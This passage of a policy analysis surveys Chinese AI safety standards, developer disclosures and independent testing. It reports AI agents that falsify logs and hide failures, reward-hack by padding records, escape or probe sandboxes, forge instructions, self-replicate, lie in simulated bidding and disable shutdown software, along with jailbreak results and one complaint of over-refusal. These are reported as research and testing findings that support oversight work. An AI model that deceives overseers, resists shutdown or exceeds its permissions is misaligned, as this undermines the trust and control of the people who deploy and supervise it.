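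WG9 also has to propose a system of AI safety standards. The existing plan, the AI Safety Standards System V1.0, dates from January 2025 and follows the first edition of the framework. As of April 2026, TC260 had not updated it to reflect the second edition, and no successor is publicly known. Without an updated plan, companies can see that TC260 is worried about deceptive models, but they can't tell whether or when it intends to write a standard that addresses such models.

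Some drafts were moving forward by the summer. WG9 held its third full meeting of 2026 at Shanghai AI Laboratory on July 18, the same day as CnAISDA's closed-door meeting in the city. *重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reported that standards in six areas would soon be open for public comment. Members also discussed safety rules for the use of AI in several industries. The news digest is a weaker source than an official notice, and "soon" does not give companies a date.

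### Grading the developer instead of the model

TC260's priorities for 2026 also include a way to assess the maturity of an organization's AI safety capability. Maturity models are common in software engineering. Assessors examine an organization's procedures, staff and records, then place it on a scale that typically runs from improvised work to well-managed routines.

Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model of this kind at CnAISDA's July meeting. It is unclear whether his model and TC260's planned standard are the same, and TC260 does not appear to have published levels or pass marks.

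A good maturity assessment could find weaknesses that a test of the model would miss. Assessors could judge whether a warning would get through by asking whether the developer keeps agents' logs, who reviews suspicious ones, and whether an engineer can report a finding to someone other than the manager responsible for the launch.

Companies may mistake a high grade for proof that a model is safe. A developer with excellent procedures could still release an agent that lies, particularly if those procedures do not include a test for lying. The grade would be most useful together with results from such a test.

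### The 2026 report on agents

In spring 2026, TC260 published a 90-page report on the safety of autonomous agents. It divides an agent's work into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with countermeasures for each, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Most of the report covers near-term problems, such as leaked data, unauthorized use of tools and failures that spread from one system to another. It also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene, which suggests some concern about loss of control.

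The report proposes eight new standards and prioritizes six of them for the next one or two years. They cover testing, connections and cooperation between agents, and the classification of agent applications. The first on the list is a general security framework.

Reports like this are several steps from law. In the foreword to another of its 2026 technical reports, on robots in industry, TC260 describes the series as research to inform standards work. A company can ignore a threat that appears only in such a report, but it would be wise to expect that threat in a later standard.

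### How far has the mandatory standard got?

The Standardization Administration of China included the planned standard on agents, *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications* (智能体应用安全基本要求), in a batch of 29 plans for mandatory standards. In its notice, it told the responsible bodies to organize the drafting, ask for comments and carry out a technical review.

The CAC is in charge of the standard. People's Posts and Telecommunications News reports in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026) that China Mobile, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and CNCERT are leading the drafting. The newspaper calls the standard the world's first mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, makes a similar claim in Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

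Approval of the plan starts the process, and no draft appears to be public yet. The drafters still have to settle the requirements and respond to comments before the standard can pass review and take effect, so Chinese companies have no new duty under it yet.

The announced scope is promising because it covers what AI does, which has replaced what AI writes as the main danger. The newspaper lists leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools and departures from the intended goal. It expects the standard to contain requirements that testers can check and to provide a legal basis for supervision, market access and technical evaluation. If that happens, a regulator could keep an agent off the market because of how it behaves.

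But the standard will cover only agents offered to the public. That could leave out an agent a developer uses in its own laboratory, where misbehavior may first appear. It might also leave out the delivery company's agent if the developer had built it only for business customers.

Researchers from at least one of the lead drafters have found that agents can falsify their work. A study by China Mobile and Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications tested ten frontier models in situations where an agent could complete its task only by doing something malicious. AI Safety in China reports that eight of the ten misbehaved in more than 65 percent of cases. Agents under apparent threat of shutdown falsified logs and hid errors. Because the study deliberately used difficult dilemmas, the rates don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. They are still a good reason to include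 such cases in the standard and to keep the logs where the agent cannot change them.

### Will soft frameworks lead to binding duties?

Some of TC260's advice is likely to become law. Sheehan and Singer compare the 2025 framework to an American standards agency's voluntary risk framework, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. The labeling standards support their view. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) excerpts the state broadcaster's interview with Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, who said the 2026 edition is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark they may follow.

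The planned agent standard also shows that officials need not wait for a new framework to make binding rules. They approved the standard weeks before TC260 released the framework's 2026 edition, and after the report on agents had proposed a series of new standards. In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and MIIT had already issued a policy naming "operational loss of control" as a risk. Outlook India reports that the policy calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents.

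Labeling may have been an easy case. Labeling serves the state's established interest in controlling content, and an inspector can see whether a label is there. Testing for deception costs more, requires access to the model's logs and may delay a product that MIIT wants to promote. TC260 turned the advice on labeling into rules within months, but it may not do the same for the rest.

The more serious criticism is that no safety duty in force seems to depend on how capable a model is. The filing rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, and the framework's grades depend heavily on where and how widely people use AI. So a company could train a far more capable model without automatically having to run another test. The export controls proposed in October 2026 would be a partial exception because they would consider how often a model escapes a sandbox, but they would apply only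 to exports.

Other binding rules do cover laboratory research. In April 2026, MIIT and nine other bodies issued ethics review measures that require companies, universities and research institutes to set up committees to review AI projects before they proceed. Some high-risk projects also need a second review by experts. These reviews could let officials or experts ask about dangerous capabilities early, but approving a research plan is different from testing the finished model. CAICT and the China Electronics Standardization Institute plan to write supporting standards, which could make the reviews more specific.

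Chinese legal scholars have proposed ways to fill the gap. Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe of Tongji University suggest sorting open-source models by capability and by how widely they might spread, and setting up a permanent center to assess them. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences want a future AI law to require developers of foundation models to monitor and assess extreme risks. But in April 2026 state media ran two articles opposing a comprehensive AI law for now, one on the grounds that conditions were not ripe.

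On this evidence, TC260's frameworks are a fairly good guide to which subjects Chinese regulators will take up, but a poor one to how strict the rules will be. The draft agent standard will be a better test. If it requires assessors to compare an agent's report with a protected log, and sets a separate pass mark for false reports, the engineer's finding would be evidence of a violation. If it requires only a written policy on permissions, her company could comply fully and still launch the same agent.

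## What do Chinese AI developers test, and what do they publish?

Chinese AI developers often find misbehavior in their own models, and several have reported it in technical papers. But they rarely publish safety results for a specific model, and even more rarely do so by its release date. In 2024, 17 companies promised rigorous testing and more openness, but the promise is voluntary and there is no penalty for breaking it.

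### Why developers see misbehavior first

Developers train agents by letting them practice, so the developers see misbehavior long before anyone outside the company does. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at DeepSeek. An agent first attempts a task in a sandbox, where it can read files, run commands and use tools. Software then scores the attempt, for example by how many tests the agent's code passes, and the training system adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely.

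If an agent can earn full marks by adding filler entries to a database until it reaches the right count, this training teaches it to do so again. Developers have a commercial reason to look for such reward hacking, because an agent that learns to cheat in training is less useful to customers.

False reports are difficult to find because DeepSeek runs so many sandboxes. One unit of its platform runs about three million a day, and a single job can request up to 32,000. If one sandbox in 100,000 contained a false report, DeepSeek would have to find 30 among those three million every day.

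Huang and colleagues write that agents are untrustworthy and may corrupt files, exhaust computing resources or disrupt other work on the platform. DeepSeek therefore separates the sandboxes from the servers that train the model, with a single gateway between them, and restricts which outside services each sandbox may use. Authorized agents can hand out computing quotas and permissions, but never more than they hold.

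Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, co-wrote the paper, as The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* points out. A DeepSeek engineer who reported a misbehaving agent should therefore not have to persuade him that agents do misbehave.

### What developers have admitted

Colville reviewed the technical papers that Chinese developers published in 2026 and found that they were all struggling with agents that game their rewards.

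| Developer | What it has reported |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Agents reached the code-sharing site GitHub although the company had denied them access, tried to forge instructions and brought down internal systems |
| Z.AI and Xiaomi | Agents used the network access in their sandboxes to look for answers outside the test |
| Alibaba | Its Qwen3.8 model tried to leave a sandbox to find answers |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing |
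| MiniMax | Models gamed their rewards when writing mathematical proofs and in training for realistic chatbots |

The Z.AI and Xiaomi cases are less alarming than they may sound, because the agents used connections their sandboxes already allowed. DeepSeek's case is more serious because its agents found another way to reach a site that the company had tried to keep them from accessing. Forging instructions also deceives the system that is supposed to control the agent.

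Colville found no paper in which an agent broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused a security incident in another organization's systems. Either this has not happened or no developer has reported it, and the papers have gaps. Moonshot does not mention whether Kimi K3 looked for answers outside its sandbox, although the model did so in an American company's test. MiniMax does not mention sandbox escapes, and Alibaba did not measure whether its models' attempts to escape succeeded.

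An agent called ROME, which an Alibaba-linked research team was developing, came closer to causing an outside incident. It connected to an external machine without being told to and diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, reports that security systems detected and stopped it. Reuters found no evidence that the agent had established itself on the external machine. The case suggests that ordinary security monitoring can catch some misbehavior that developers have not thought to test for. Such monitoring would be less help with a false report, which need not cause unusual network traffic.

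In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper on how to reward coding agents reliably. The team concluded that reward hacking is an inevitable result of training a model hard toward an imperfect goal, and that developers cannot simply patch it. If that is right, the engineer's manager would be making a serious mistake by treating the duplicate records as an ordinary bug. He could fix the record count and still have an agent prone to taking other shortcuts.

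### The tests behind the Reuters report

Reuters reported on September 29, 2026, that Chinese AI agents had learned to deceive people, get around restrictions and hide failures. Its reporters examined more than 200 documents and identified at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described such behavior. Most of the evidence came from existing research, including many experiments designed to provoke failures, rather than from newly discovered accidents.

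One of these studies closely resembles the case of the padded database. In December 2025, researchers from Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published tests in which 11 agents ran into broken tools, missing files and other obstacles. Agents using Chinese models and agents using American ones guessed at answers, substituted other sources, simulated results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The researchers told Reuters that these were not hallucinations, because the agents had information showing that they had failed or could not do the task.

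In March 2026, a team from the AI security laboratory of the Chinese company 360 and three universities (Beihang, Peking and Nottingham's campus in Ningbo) reported on AI agents that competed for simulated business contracts. Each agent knew what its product could do and what the customer needed. Agents made at least one false claim in 88 percent of sessions with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Preview, 84 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 88 percent with Moonshot's Kimi K2. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception increased by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models produced similar results.

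Lying could help the agents win in these tests, and a single exaggeration was enough for a session to count, so the rates don't measure how often the same models lie in routine work. But the setting is realistic, since Chinese government guidance from May 2026 lists bidding for contracts among the possible uses of agents.

Reuters also traced one of Fudan University's self-replication cases to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which copied itself without being told to after finding information that it would be replaced. Of the cases the article describes in detail, only ROME and DeepSeek's agents appear to have misbehaved while their own developers were building or training them.

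The investigation found no evidence that a Chinese agent had independently escaped to the wider internet or evaded shutdown. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an American nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, told Reuters that the cases were not particularly dangerous at current capability levels, but he expects misbehavior to become harder to handle as agents become more competent. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they encountered incidents like those in the United States, though DeepSeek's account suggests that they are already encountering milder versions.

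### What 17 companies promised

On December 24, 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Zhipu, now known as Z.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* lists six pledges:

- Give dedicated safety teams the resources they need.
- Test models rigorously, for example through red-teaming.
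- Strengthen data security.
- Secure the software and hardware that AI runs on.
- Be more transparent and make outside oversight possible.
- Research frontier safety, particularly for agents and robots.

CAICT asked the companies to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by March 15, 2025, so it could compile good practices for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. This went further than many voluntary pledges, but the companies would report to CAICT, not to the public.

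Three Chinese companies have also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which date from an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They put more emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds. Without a threshold, a company can test a model thoroughly and then decide what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance elsewhere was uneven.

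The Chinese commitments reissued in July 2025 under CnAISDA's name put slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. Signing them turned out to be a poor guide to a developer's openness. DeepSeek was missing from this second round, which was a bad sign, but it later published the most detailed account of misbehaving agents from any Chinese developer.

The pledge of transparency had produced little by the end of 2025. In December, an expert panel convened by the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, found that DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud had not published a safety framework. Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that all the Chinese companies received grades in the D range and that no company in the study scored above a C. The panel did credit China's binding rules on content labeling and incident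 reporting with making Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some points.

Some companies appear to be making progress on safety teams. Alibaba, Z.AI and Xiaomi have begun to set up internal safety evaluation teams, according to a summary of the Reuters investigation by the Arabic-language outlet El Balad. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, has reportedly created an AI data and safety department with the same rank as Seed, its model-building division. But TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) relies on another press report, and ByteDance does not appear to have publicly confirmed the new department.

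The ByteDance department grew out of a data team founded in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department's reported work includes finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. This can make a model safer, since small amounts of flawed data can make it dishonest, but none of the reported tasks involves testing whether a finished agent lies.

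### Only 31 results for 857 releases

In October 2026, the American research firm SemiAnalysis published the broadest count so far of what Chinese developers disclose. It reviewed 857 models that nine companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun.

SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. Nine of those, or 1.1 percent of all releases, had a result available by launch. The other 22 results came later, which for an open-weight model is too late to keep a dangerous version from spreading.

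The researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases. That leaves 13, which presumably came with safety information too general to count.

SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it concerned a named model and contained either a figure or a substantive conclusion. The result could cover harmful output, resistance to jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek's public statement that it evaluates its models and tests them with simulated attacks would not qualify, because it gives no results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek has also disclosed the kind of specific and unflattering result SemiAnalysis was looking for: jailbreaks succeeded against one of its models up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

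The method makes the percentage look worse for companies that release many versions of a model. According to Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site, SemiAnalysis did not apply a result for a main model to its other sizes and versions. A company that releases a model in six sizes and publishes tests only for the largest gets credit for one release in six, while a company that does the same testing on a model with only one size gets full credit. SemiAnalysis therefore warns against using the figures to rank companies by safety. The count also includes 116 research models, which may never have had many users.

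Developers may also run tests without publishing the results. The public filing process requires companies to assess their services and send the reports to the regulator. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release without saying so. Nobody has publicly verified this claim, and even if it is true, customers and outside researchers can't use the results.

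The report gives no comparable figure for American developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but they also release minor versions, and nobody knows how the companies would score under the same rules. The count therefore shows that disclosure in China is rare, but not how far it lags behind disclosure in the United States.

SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control. Those are the tests an official would most want to see before deciding whether to delay a release. This finding is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on how many small models a company releases.

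### Z.AI holds back GLM-5.3 for two weeks

Z.AI came closest to treating a release as a safety decision. On August 14, 2026, it announced GLM-5.3, a model trained specifically to get better at finding security flaws. The company warned that the model was so good at finding and exploiting such flaws that it would delay releasing the weights (the model's trained parameters) for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

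Selected security partners received access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the two weeks as a safety evaluation with vetted partners. The weights were publicly available by August 31.

Z.AI published several measures of how well GLM-5.3 could find and exploit security flaws. The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find knownflaws, and beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn real flaws into working attacks, only those two scored higher among the models Z.AI tested. The company also said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious or critical, and listed them on a public site that it later took down.

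These figures show why Z.AI was worried, but not what the evaluation found. Z.AI does not appear to have named its partners or published their results, so outsiders can't tell whether the partners found a serious problem, whether the company fixed it, or what result would have made it wait longer.

The delay was still notable. *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) counts the staged release and a large investment in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, among the most significant frontier safety moves by any Chinese developer. Other developers may follow. Concordia AI reported in late October that Moonshot was curbing offensive cyber uses of its Kimi models.

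The safeguards last only as long as the company controls the model, and Z.AI acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require users to register for access to their models most capable of attacks. The lasting benefit of Z.AI's delay may have been that it gave defenders time to repair flaws before attackers had the same tool. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

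Open models can help defenders in other ways. Hugging Face, the American platform that hosts many of them, used the earlier GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach by OpenAI's agents after leading American models refused to help. Delaying GLM-5.3 longer or restricting it permanently would also have kept it from defenders in that position.

Z.AI's warning was about what attackers could do with GLM-5.3, not whether the model stays within its own limits. In late September, Alibaba published a comparison of its latest model with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.AI. GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave its sandbox to look for answers. Alibaba competes with Z.AI, so another laboratory should repeat the test, though Alibaba also reported such attempts by its own model.

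GrizzlyBear5678 complained in *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, a post on GLM-5.3's Hugging Face page, that the model's caution sometimes made it impossible to get anything done. One anonymous complaint is weak evidence, but a model can easily refuse too many of its users' requests and also overstep its own permissions. Security partners who tested only whether GLM-5.3 refused dangerous requests would not have noticed the second problem.

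## Can anyone outside the state and the developers check Chinese models?

Outsiders can check Chinese models fairly well once the public can use them. Concordia AI, a private research group based in Beijing and Singapore, scores models from Chinese and foreign developers for frontier risks. Foreign institutes can also test many Chinese models because the weights are open. But none of these testers appears to have a right to examine a model before release, and developers may start to withhold the weights of their most capable models.

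### Who is behind Concordia AI?

Brian Tse founded and runs Concordia AI. The group calls itself a social enterprise, a term that describes its aims more than its legal form or ownership. The summary of its main testing project, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, names no funder.

Concordia works closely with state institutions, though it is not part of the state. It wrote a risk framework with the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety. In summer 2026 it held a safety forum in Shanghai alongside the World AI Conference. Its list of speakers includes Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, two leading figures in CnAISDA, and the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio.

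The group also has contacts abroad. In December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation held a closed-door workshop on safety testing for more than 20 specialists from over six countries. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

These ties probably make officials more likely to listen to Concordia than to most private groups, but they also give Concordia a reason not to offend officials. Concordia has also helped the developer Z.AI write a risk framework, which raises the same concern as CAICT's work with Alibaba. Still, Concordia is closer to an independent auditor than CAICT is, because no ministry or developer is known to control it and it publishes findings about named companies' models.

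### How the monitoring platform works

Concordia launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in November 2025. The first report covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control.

For each kind of risk, the platform gives a model a capability score and a safety score, both based on existing benchmarks. For cyber risk, for example, one capability benchmark consists of hacking exercises, while safety benchmarks measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. The platform combines the two scores into a risk index, which rises with capability and falls with safety.

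Concordia's summary does not give the formula, so nobody can recalculate an index from it. A made-up formula shows why the two underlying scores matter more than the index. Suppose the index were the capability score multiplied by the share of safety points the model failed to earn. A model with 80 for capability and 75 for safety would get 80 × 0.25, or 20. A model with 40 for capability and 50 for safety would get 40 × 0.5, also 20. The second model mainly needs better safeguards, while the first could become far more dangerous if someone removed its safeguards.

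### What Concordia found

Concordia's headline result in 2025 was that the highest risk index recorded so far had risen within a year by 31 percent for cyberattacks, 38 percent for biological risks, 17 percent for chemical risks and 50 percent for loss of control. This measure tracks only the riskiest model to date, so it can never fall, and a single careless release could raise it even while most models became safer.

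The results for individual companies are more useful. In the cyber, biological and chemical areas, the indices for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models rose early and then declined. The biological risk index for Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply. The sharp increase in loss-of-control risk came from Grok, made by the American company xAI, so the 50 percent rise is not necessarily a finding about China.

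Models that reason before they answer were much more capable than others but about equally safe. Many models also had weak safeguards:

| Benchmark | What it measures | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | Resistance to 31 jailbreak methods | 40% of models scored above 80 | 20% scored below 60 |
| SciKnowEval | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 40% refused over 80% of them | 35% refused fewer than half |
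| SOSBench-Bio | Refusal of harmful biology questions | 15% refused over 80% | 35% refused fewer than 20% |
| SOSBench-Chem | Refusal of harmful chemistry questions | 30% refused over 80% | 25% refused fewer than 40% |
| MASK | Honesty under pressure | Four models scored above 80 | 30% scored below 50 |

Concordia treats honesty as an early warning sign for loss of control, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is similar to the engineer's concern about the padded database. But MASK, the honesty test that Concordia and Shanghai AI Laboratory both used, doesn't check an agent's report of a failed task against the log, so a good score would not rule out the problem she is concerned about.

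Concordia's May 2026 finding that safety against loss of control had stalled came from the platform's first-quarter report. Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference on July 19 and announced in August that several models had crossed a key threshold.

The severalfold rise in risk indices that Concordia reported at the same time is far larger than any increase in the first report. More capable models are one likely cause, but the new version of the platform may also use different benchmarks or combine them differently. The best check would be to rescore older models under version 2.0. If their indices also jumped, the change in method would explain part of the rise.

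### A Beijing start on independent testing

A second Chinese group, Fangcun AI, has tested a single model in more depth. The group is based in Beijing, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash to see whether an agent running on the model would exceed its instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people.

The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model behaved better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including scenarios that involved blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. When the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere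 with it.

The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that a clear instruction greatly reduces this fault. But developers should not rely on one, since the agent that stopped the other program also had a clear instruction. Fangcun also found that the model often seemed to recognize it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use.

Fangcun calls itself an independent third party and discloses more about its relationship with the developer than Concordia's summary does. It says DeepSeek gave it no money, free computing resources or special access, and that it used the same paid connection as any other customer. Its report names a leading Chinese company and describes failures to shut down, which no published CAICT result does. So private testers in China can publish such findings, at least about a model that is already on sale and did better than its predecessors.

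### What foreign testers found

Foreign tests of DeepSeek began within weeks of when it became widely known in early 2025. Researchers from the American company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried to get its R1 model to answer harmful prompts, and every attempt succeeded. According to Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals*, the same attacks worked 26 percent of the time on OpenAI's o1 and 36 percent on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The project cost less than $50, so a university or a newspaper could easily afford a basic outside check.

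SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, later tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on cyber and biological tasks and found it only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or risky biology tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals is a flaw in the product, but it let outsiders measure what the model can do.

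Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have more resources and can obtain special access to American models. They tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, a week after the model's launch. They switched off the safeguards of the American models they used for comparison, so that refusals would not hide what those models could do.

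The assessment used two tests. ExploitBench contains 41 tasks based on real flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The other test, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the assessment.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
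| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | — |
| Tasks in which the model reached the most serious outcome | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | — | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks a month earlier. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which shows that it can break into a small, poorly defended network without human help once it has initial access. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The simulated network had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

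The institutes found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and the British institute also found weaknesses in DeepSeek's safeguards that month. In another analysis, summarized in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the British institute found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones on cyber tasks during the year, which makes weak safeguards matter more.

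### Who found that Kimi K3 had left its sandbox?

Accounts of the Kimi K3 sandbox incident differ on who ran the test. In September 2026, The Standard wrote that the model had bypassed the British institute's sandbox, which suggests that the institute ran the test. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) places the test in the United Kingdom.

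The American cybersecurity company Frontier Security tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, using sandbox software that the British institute had developed. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports this, drawing on the company's own post. RANE's *China Moonshot AI escapes sandbox during testing* (2026) and an earlier news story, The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, give the same account. The joint British and American assessment does not mention the escape.

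The best-known case of a Chinese model leaving a sandbox came from a private company's test of the model's skill at cyber defense. The model was publicly available, so the company presumably needed no permission from Moonshot. This supports having many outside testers, because one may come across misbehavior that the others were not looking for.

The incident is weaker evidence of unusual ability. Frontier Security said an error in the sandbox's setup had left a way out, and Kimi K3 had not needed a sophisticated attack. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had left test environments after similar errors, according to Engadget. Kimi K3 caused no known direct harm, but it reached information beyond the limits the testers had meant to set. Frontier Security warned that other capable models could probably find the same shortcut.

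### What outside tests miss

Open weights let an outsider repeat a test on exactly the same model, which an online service does not guarantee. A university could give an open-weight version of the engineer's agent a database transfer that is bound to fail, keep the log, and see how often the agent pads the records. Her employer could not stop the experiment or change the model halfway through.

But weights do not show how a model behaved during training, which rewards taught it to cheat, or how many warnings the developer saw and ignored. Outsiders know that DeepSeek's agents misbehaved in training, for example, only because the company described it.

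Outsiders also can't see a model that a company is already using in-house. Delaney's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* notes that frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them. It proposes a common format for reporting the risks of this use to regulators under Californian, New York and European rules. A Chinese developer that wrote much of its own code with an unreleased agent would be exposed to the agent's mistakes, and no foreign institute could test for them.

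When a company hosts a model, its filters can make the service safer than the model itself, so test results for one may not hold for the other. The British and American institutes could run only some of their cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted.

Size is another obstacle. The Wire China's *Can China keep its AI open* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. Anyone may download the model, but few universities or nonprofits could run it themselves.

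### Do foreign findings change anything in China?

There is little evidence that foreign assessments influence Chinese developers, though some of the timing suggests they might. Moonshot still released Kimi K3's weights four days after the British and American assessment appeared. It later restricted offensive cyber uses, and the foreign criticism may have contributed to that, but so may customers, Chinese officials or Moonshot's own tests.

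Regulators are aware of the problem. Wang Lihong of the internet regulator warned about sandboxes less than four weeks after Frontier Security's announcement, but she had a larger American case to worry about, since OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, covered the Kimi K3 incident, but its coverage is a poor guide to what mainland readers learned about it.

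Developers have often been slow to respond to outside assessors. DeepSeek did not immediately reply to Reuters about Fangcun's results. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer a survey for the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. xAI and the French company Mistral did not answer it either, so the lack of response is not limited to Chinese companies.

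Chinese officials can also dismiss warnings from foreign governments more easily than domestic ones. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing frontier development, the state-run China Daily called the proposal a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. An official could say much the same about an American report on a Chinese competitor's weaknesses. A similar finding from Fangcun or Concordia would be harder to dismiss, and a Chinese laboratory could download the model and test the foreign claim itself.

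### How restricted release would narrow this route

Chinese officials and scholars are discussing limits on open weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a proposal that the legal scholar Chen Bing presented in May 2026 at a roundtable of the Supreme People's Court:

- Developers would register basic, general-purpose open models with the regulator.
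- Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Developers would in principle not open models that bear on national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the release of weights that could help someone make components of biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. These ideas are not law, but the Commerce Ministry has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models. At those meetings, officials also raised the possibility of treating leaks of AI technology as an offense under the National Security Law. If they defined a leak broadly, that could make it dangerous for an employee to show an outside tester an unreleased model.

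Beijing also has strong reasons to keep models open. Cheung and Wang explain that open release lets developers worldwide improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of computing power. Open release also helps domestic chipmakers adapt their products, and it lets Chinese banks, ministries and the military run models offline without depending on a supplier. In July 2026 Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks a major security incident could change the government's position, and that the government might then become more closed instead of sharing what had happened.

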